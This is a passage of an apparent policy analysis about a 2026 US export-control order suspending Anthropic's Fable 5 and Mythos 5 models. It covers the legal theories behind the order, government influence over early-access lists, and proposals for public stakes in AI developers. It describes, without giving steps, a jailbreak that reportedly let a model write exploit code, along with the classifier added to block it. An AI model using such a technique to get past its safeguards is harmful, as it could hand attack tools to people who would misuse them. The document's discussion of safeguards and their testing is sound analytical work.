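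Lawyers call such an order an "is informed" letter because BIS informs one company that it now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The Anthropic order instead covered foreigners of every nationality.

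The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, a company that releases such technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle is treated as exporting it to India. This rule let Lutnick's order reach foreign users inside the United States.

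Anthropic could not identify these users. An email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship, and an IP address at best shows where someone is. Anthropic would also have needed each user's immigration status, because lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the regulations.

Business accounts were even harder to screen for foreign users. A company may connect Claude to its own software, and Anthropic then receives requests from a program instead of a named person. The National Law Review warned that the company's foreign employees and contractors could be using the model through that program. Some tools also send requests automatically. A customer with only American offices could cause a violation without knowing it. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

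Anthropic faced penalties for any mistake and had no time to build a system for checking users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make the disruption the order caused more visible. But Commerce's later partial exemption supports Anthropic's account of the practical problem, since officials did not try to sort users by nationality either and instead approved whole organizations, including their foreign employees.

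### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Sacks made most of the public case for the order, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that a member of the public could have used Fable 5 to access hacking abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted partners, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits a rule about foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, but the government has not publicly confirmed that the concern prompted the order.

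Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws Anthropic had seen it find were minor and already known. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

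By June 30 Anthropic had given a fuller account, which added that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government has published nothing that contradicts the results. Kessler said only that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, and that CAISI handles such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

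On June 14 more than a hundred security executives and experts, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the ban, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported. They wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized the letter, and nearly 150 people had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The argument that the order hurt defenders is stronger for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, than for Fable 5, which attackers could also use.

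The government's decision to target only Anthropic also needs explaining. If Jassy was right to worry about every frontier model, restricting one company's products left most of the danger in place. Sacks would answer that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem. The other possible explanation is hostility left over from the Pentagon dispute, a suspicion Hegseth encouraged by publicly celebrating the order. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

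### The terms of restoration

Access came back in two stages, beginning on June 26, when Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the license requirement for organizations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the model, because they could check a list of organizations but not the general public.

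Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not return to all its former users. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, so the company continued to share decisions about access after the legal requirement had ended. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim in July that the government does not approve releases.

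Anthropic made one technical change before Fable 5 returned, adding a new classifier trained to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The company's other commitments concern future models. Before releasing a model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic engineers will work alongside the evaluators. It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, but did not say how much. The agreement therefore reserves computing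 capacity for the government that it might otherwise have been able to demand under the Defense Production Act.

It is unclear which of these promises, if any, were conditions for lifting the order. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate. Anthropic described some of its commitments as continuing earlier work and others as its own proposals.

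Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, weaker models could do the same thing as Amazon's finding, so it would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given both sides a more definite basis for their arguments on June 12.

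### Is using a model an export?

Export controls were easier to apply when the controlled item had to move. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, a prompt travels to a server and a reply comes back, but the model's weights don't move. The legal question is which part of this exchange, if any, is the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Fit with existing rules |
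|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them and anyone sent a copy | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular replies, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, if a reply contains information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poor, because Commerce has long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

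Lutnick's order depended on the broadest of these theories. For a user inside the United States, the rules require a "release" of technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology. A person chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights or code.

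BIS had also taken this view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill's supporters evidently thought BIS lacked that power, though a court would not treat an unenacted bill as proof.

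The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model's ability, access gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

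A control on dangerous replies would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would justify blocking only those replies, not every foreign user's harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe. Commerce could defend the wider ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous replies from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

### Could the order have survived a court challenge?

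Legion LegalTech, an American startup with employees in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic itself did not need to win a lawsuit to get its models back.

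A court challenge to the order would start at a disadvantage. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that helped Anthropic win in California. A challenger would have to show that Commerce clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to officials who act quickly against a claimed security threat.

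The order's breadth would still have been hard to defend. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries but applied it to nationals of other countries, including Canada and Germany. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The four House members also asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice steps for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler's answer about "is informed" letters explains why he thought the letter needed no outside approval, but it does not show that Commerce took those steps.

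Some of the other arguments against the order are weaker. One is that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and millions of people had used Fable 5. But they had only sent it prompts, and if remote use does not release a model, it is difficult to argue that it disseminates one. Legion also argued that the model's outputs were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects, but Lutnick did not rely on that law.

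If a court had reached the merits, it would probably have rejected the ban on ordinary remote use without ruling out controls on foreign employees' access to the weights. An emergency ruling restoring the models within days was much less likely. Commerce could have strengthened its legal position by publishing a rule that set technical thresholds for all developers. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary export category, 0Y521, for this purpose.

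Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that a judge had nothing left to stop. Legion would answer that Commerce might issue another such order. Kessler gave that answer some support at the July hearing reported by S&P Global, where he said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models and that developers tempted to skip the president's voluntary process now knew it.

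## Government influence over early-access lists

Developers give a short list of organizations access to some frontier models weeks or months before the public. During 2026, US officials took a growing part in choosing who was on these lists. In one case they used a legal order. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic, he decided which institutions could use Mythos 5. In other cases officials objected to a developer's plans or asked it to change them.

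### Project Glasswing and the case for defenders first

Anthropic itself drew up its first early-access list for a Mythos model. On April 7, 2026, it announced that it would offer Mythos Preview to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing and did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were eleven companies and nonprofits, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and offered the group up to $100 million of free use.

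Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but partners were to use it for defensive work such as scanning their own code. Early access lets a software maker find a flaw and send users a fix before an attacker with a similar model finds it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

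Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that the institute called it a "step up" from earlier models but described a narrower danger, to systems with weak security. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on launch day in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

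The value of a head start depends on how fast partners with early access can repair the flaws they find. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws on its first day and can repair five a week. It can repair 10 during a two-week head start and 70 during a fourteen-week one. Adding more organizations to the early-access list does little for this company, which needs time and engineers.

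Adding organizations to the list does help when the flaws are in software that no current partner maintains. A hospital that runs Microsoft's products becomes safer when Microsoft fixes them, even if the hospital never uses the model. But Microsoft will not check software that the hospital wrote itself.

### The White House objects to a larger group

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, and members of the administration told the company they disagreed. An unnamed administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg's Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Some reports, including The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), gave the number as 120, which appears to include the 50 or so existing users.

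Officials were reportedly worried about security and about Anthropic's computing capacity. Every additional organization with access is another place where someone could misuse or steal it. White House adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview, and more users could have slowed its work. If that was part of the motive, officials were protecting the government's own priority access, much as a rated order would, but without paying for it or following any legal procedure.

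The government's demand for Anthropic's models was also likely to grow. Axios reported in May that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies adopt new Anthropic models even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. By then, senior officials including White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become more involved, according to Claims Journal (2026).

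On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, twice as many as officials had opposed in April. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others, but it did not say whether officials had agreed to the organizations chosen. Officials later complained that some Mythos partners were too close to China, which suggests they had not approved every partner.

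OpenAI also restricted access to some of its cyber tools. On May 7 it began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, to a small group of vetted teams, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites CNBC and The Decoder. OpenAI's group of partners for its cybersecurity model is called Daybreak. The Machine Herald also reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's restrictions as "fear-based marketing" only days before that release. Both companies had therefore accepted restricted lists before the government asked OpenAI to use one for a general-purpose release.

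### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

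On Wednesday, June 24, Altman told employees about the limited preview, The Information reported. He also discussed the model that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on Friday, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit applied to all three versions of the model, including the two cheaper ones.

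In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the preview "at their request". It objected to making this a permanent practice, saying that would keep the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders, whose needs are also cited as a reason for early access.

OpenAI's own tests did not put the model in its most dangerous category. Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still cited the uncertainty of such tests as one reason for a phased release. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post on X, reproduced by the Center for American Progress, and said the company had been planning an open one.

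#### Who chose the 20 companies?

Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation. Altman went further in a memo to employees, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI gave Fortune a third account, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

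These accounts are consistent if OpenAI proposed the customers and waited for officials to respond before admitting them. Officials would then have had an effective veto for as long as OpenAI chose to honor their objections. None of the accounts mentions a customer that officials rejected, so it is unclear whether officials changed the list.

On July 7 OpenAI announced that all three versions would launch publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" after testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that any testing was voluntary.

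### Gold Eagle and the report of an approval rule

Five days after GPT-5.6 became public, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 called for. Several agencies run it with companies and open-source groups. It collects reports of flaws, coordinates checks on them, decides which are most urgent and passes the information to people who can make repairs. It is also meant to keep organizations from duplicating scans, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Some reports described the program as a new gatekeeper for frontier models, but its announced purpose was more limited.

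SecurityWeek noted that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, it did not name the participating companies or explain how it would rank flaws. According to CyberScoop, a senior official told reporters on a background call that the program would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find flaws. The announcement gave the program no role in approving who may use a model. The law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), treated early access to models as a separate part of the executive order that the announcement did not affect.

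Three days later, on July 17, CNBC gave a different account in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). It cited two people familiar with the matter for the general claim that the administration was dictating who could use the latest models. It cited only one person for each of two more specific claims, that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access to new models and that future partner lists would require explicit government approval. The Next Web then reported the approval requirement as fact.

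The White House told CNBC that it does not approve releases and that companies decide their timing and scope. This does not fully address influence over early-access lists, because officials could let a company choose the release date and still object to particular customers.

| Source | Account of the government's role | How the source could know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public statement | OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request and shared partners' participation | It took part in the talks, but chose its words for the public and officials |
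| Altman's memo, as Quartz reported it | Officials approved GPT-5.6 access customer by customer | He took part in the talks and was writing to his own staff |
| Two people who spoke to CNBC | The administration dictates who gets the latest models | CNBC called them familiar with the matter but did not give their positions |
| One person who spoke to CNBC | Future lists will need explicit approval | Perhaps knew of a plan, which could still change |
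| White House official | The government does not approve releases | Knows the official policy, but has a reason to deny running a licensing system |

Altman's memo is the best evidence that officials helped choose the customers for GPT-5.6, but it does not show that they made approval a standing rule. CNBC's sources may have been describing a proposal, or applying what happened with GPT-5.6 to later models. Nobody has published a document that requires developers to get their lists approved or gives Gold Eagle the job of approving them.

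A later change at Anthropic is also evidence against a strict approval rule. On October 6 the company opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members move into the level called Specialized Access. Anthropic's notice does not mention government approval, although officials might still comment privately on particular applicants.

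### Seeking trusted-partner status

Companies soon wanted to join the "other trusted partners" that Executive Order 14409 places next in line after the government. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini advised interested clients to approach the government carefully, because officials might ask them to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. For example, a bank might have to tell the government where its own systems are weak to get a better security tool.

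By September, membership was "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, but people outside the administration did not understand how it chose members. The order names no partners, and Nolan reported that the White House had kept both the August framework and the list private. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had noted that it was unclear who would qualify.

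A company that wanted early access, such as an electric utility, also could not tell whether to contact the developer, the government or both. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic selected the partners. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI submitted names to officials, who responded. If CNBC's source was right, the White House would make the final decision on later lists.

Anthropic had at least published a general reason for its choices. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Outsiders can ask why one company met that standard and another did not. The government could publish similar criteria without revealing its secret tests of models, because criteria about who depends on a company's software don't disclose what a model can do.

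#### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI and Google also limited initial access to their next flagship models. OpenAI gave a limited set of organizations access to GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days, according to its launch announcement. Business Today reported that Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it had announced on September 30.

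Without evidence of a request from officials, neither limited launch should be counted as a case of government control over the list. OpenAI had its own reason for caution, because it had classified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

### Weighing the benefits and costs

The restricted lists for Project Glasswing and GPT-5.6 served different purposes. Glasswing gave defenders months to find and repair flaws. GPT-5.6's 13-day preview was too short for many repairs, but it gave officials and OpenAI time to test the safeguards. A government that mainly wants defenders to be ready needs to give organizations that maintain widely used software a long head start. It does not need to choose customers if its main aim is to test safeguards, because evaluators can test them before anyone else gets the model.

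Choosing customers gives officials a chance to reward friends or punish critics. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that, without published criteria or an appeal, a company left off a list has no legal remedy. The US government's conflict with Anthropic gives critics a concrete reason for concern, although the public accounts of GPT-5.6 do not show that officials turned away a customer for political reasons. RUSI, a British defense think tank, warned in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about access were quietly moving out of open political debate.

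A developer that controls the list also has a reason to favor companies that buy a lot from it, and CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business customers. Government review could correct this by adding, for example, a water utility that spends little on AI but serves millions of people. It could also make the favoritism worse if officials know mainly the companies that can afford to lobby them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had shown its August framework mostly to large companies. Published criteria would help reduce favoritism by both developers and officials.

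Early access also has commercial value. A general-purpose model that is good at finding software flaws is usually good at writing software too, so the companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had 13 days with a tool their competitors lacked. That probably gave them only a small advantage. Longer programs matter more, especially for security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could use what they learned in Glasswing to improve their products. Limiting partners to defensive work reduces this advantage, but security firms keep some of it because they sell defensive products.

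Some of Trump's allies thought the restrictions were already going too far. Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, warned later that month that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He had more reason to worry on July 17, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC reported that the open-weight model had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and had beaten them on at least one independent benchmark.

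Anyone can download Kimi K3, so US officials cannot limit access to a list of customers. It appeared about 14 weeks after Mythos Preview and eight days after GPT-5.6's public release. Its benchmark results do not prove that it finds software flaws as well as either model, but government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

A restricted list can delay attackers only until they can get a comparable model elsewhere. After that, it mostly burdens defenders who follow the rules, while attackers use an open model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individual researchers and maintainers would probably need the best defensive tools. Glasswing had room for about 200 organizations. Quickly widening access to those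 who maintain important software would do more for security than carefully vetting a list that stays small.

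## Public shares and nationalization

US officials influenced who received Mythos and GPT-5.6, although the government owned no share of either developer. During 2026, politicians and executives proposed giving the government or the public part ownership of these companies. Their proposals ranged from a gift of a few percent of the stock to public ownership of half, and some writers wanted a complete takeover. By early December, the administration had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Congress had not passed a bill to create one.

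### From OpenAI's offer to the Sanders bill

The idea of a public stake in OpenAI came from the company itself. Altman reportedly raised it with President Trump in 2025 (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including people who own no stocks, a share of the growth from AI. The fund could buy stakes in AI companies and other businesses that use AI.

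Trump confirmed on June 5 that he was interested. Deutscher reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) that he told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the companies. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), he called this "a beautiful thing", and people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Stan noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that no legal mechanism existed for such a transfer.

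On July 2, the Financial Times reported a more definite plan, in which Altman had suggested that each leading US developer give 5 percent of its shares to a common fund. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so its contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion, as Ziady calculated in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). The newspaper's sources said the talks were at an early stage and the plan might need an act of Congress. It probably would, because a federal fund would be paying households, and the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without Congress's approval.

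OpenAI had its own reasons to make the offer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that a tie to the government just before a stock market listing would help protect the company from regulation. OpenAI would also not be at a disadvantage if every rival gave up the same 5 percent, but none is known to have agreed. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

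Trump has left open the idea of government stakes in AI companies but has not acted on it. In October, when TIME asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might." Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia* reports that he also ruled out nationalizing the leading developers. In late November he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia. Officials told Semafor on December 1 that he was serious but had not raised the idea with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

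Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a much larger share. On June 18 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would place a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs'* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported before he introduced the bill that the government would hold voting shares and have as many board seats as the other owners. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and could block company decisions it judged harmful to the public, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*.

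Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Half of the companies' stock would be worth $7 trillion only if the companies were worth $14 trillion together. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth less than $3 trillion combined, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies. The bill could include enough of them because its definition also covers data centers and computing infrastructure.

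The payments could also erode the public's control. A developer that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell a twentieth of its shares each year to make the payments. After ten years, its 50 percent holding would shrink to about 30 percent. Congress could avoid this by making the payments depend on dividends, but households might then wait years for their first check.

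The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sanders can reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats, but Trump could veto it.

### What a stake gives its owner

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any dividend and usually to a vote on directors and mergers. A board seat gives its holder confidential information and a say in major decisions, and a golden share can add a veto. The federal government has tried several of these arrangements since 2025. It has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

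The US government's largest investment is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it committed $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the stock. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion of this came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program for making military chips. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but has very little say in how the company operates, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

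The government has more power at US Steel but no comparable financial interest. It received a golden share in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The share lets the president name one director and veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. After officials reportedly threatened to use the share that September, US Steel reversed a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois.

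A January 2026 rule lets Nvidia sell certain AI chips to China if the US government gets part of the proceeds, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Mint puts the government's part at 15 to 20 percent, but Trump had announced 25 percent for the H200 chip in December 2025. The arrangement gives the government no shares, vote or board seat in Nvidia. Its power over the sales comes from its authority to refuse an export license.

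| Right | What it gives the government | Example | Power over who uses a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Money from particular sales | Nvidia's chip sales to China | None |
| Ordinary shares | Part of any dividends, gains in value and votes | Intel | Little, unless the holding is large |
| Board seat | Inside information and a part in decisions | The Sanders plan | Some, depending on the number of seats |
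| Veto | Power to stop listed decisions | US Steel's golden share | Strong, if the list includes model releases |
| Contract for access | Use of the product on agreed terms | The Pentagon's AI contracts | Over the government's own use only |

Owning shares does not entitle the government to use a company's products. The Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock in the magnet maker MP Materials in 2025, but it secured the magnets through a separate purchase agreement. If the government wanted early access to OpenAI's models, it would need a contract, a priority order under the Defense Production Act or the company's consent.

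A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give the government almost no control. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and 5 percent of the votes could not change that. In June, officials got the general release of GPT-5.6 delayed by asking for it, but the votes from such a stake could not have forced the delay.

The income would also be modest. A fund that paid out 5 percent a year on $42.6 billion would distribute $2.13 billion, or about $6 per American. A 5 percent stake in Anthropic would be worth roughly $80 billion, close to the $81.3 billion the company raised in its record stock market listing, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). With both companies in the fund, each American would receive about $18 a year. The payments could grow with the companies, but at these valuations they would not come close to replacing lost wages.

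A government with 5 percent of a company might still have more influence than other small shareholders because it also regulates the company and buys from it, but it already has that influence without owning shares. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive two weeks after removing him, and the White House said Trump had been "totally involved". Huang denied that Trump had pressured the board.

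### What full nationalization would require

Nationalization means the government takes ownership and control of a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew wide attention to the possibility in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that startups could not protect the weights of superhuman systems from Chinese spies, and he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought companies would probably join through contracts or a joint venture rather than be seized outright. An April 2026 magazine article reposted on libretechni.ca suggested that he "may have been prescient", citing Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

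Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected the government to gain control more gradually. In August 2024 they described a "soft nationalization", in which the government uses oversight, security rules and contracts while the companies stay in private hands. The events of 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The government restricted particular models and negotiated over tests, but Anthropic sold shares to the public in November instead of joining a state project. However, Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he also expected the companies to keep a large role.

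#### The president needs Congress

The main precedent on seizing companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered giving presidents that power in 1947 but declined.

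In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will. A president who seized Anthropic without a statute would be in much the same position as Truman. The Defense Production Act would not authorize the seizure, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders, but that law fits AI models poorly.

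Congress could pass a new law, as it did for nuclear material in 1946. The government would then have to pay the owners, because the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally set that compensation at the property's fair market value.

Sanders tries to avoid this cost by calling his transfer a tax. The Supreme Court has said that taxes are not takings, which helps him. Opponents would answer that a law giving the government half of a few companies amounts to a seizure. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Nobody has tested a stock tax of this kind in court, so its supporters cannot count on getting the shares for free.

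#### What it would cost

onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) put Anthropic's value at just over $1.6 trillion on December 4. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its next funding round, up from $852 billion in March.

| Share taken | OpenAI at $852 billion, with Anthropic | OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
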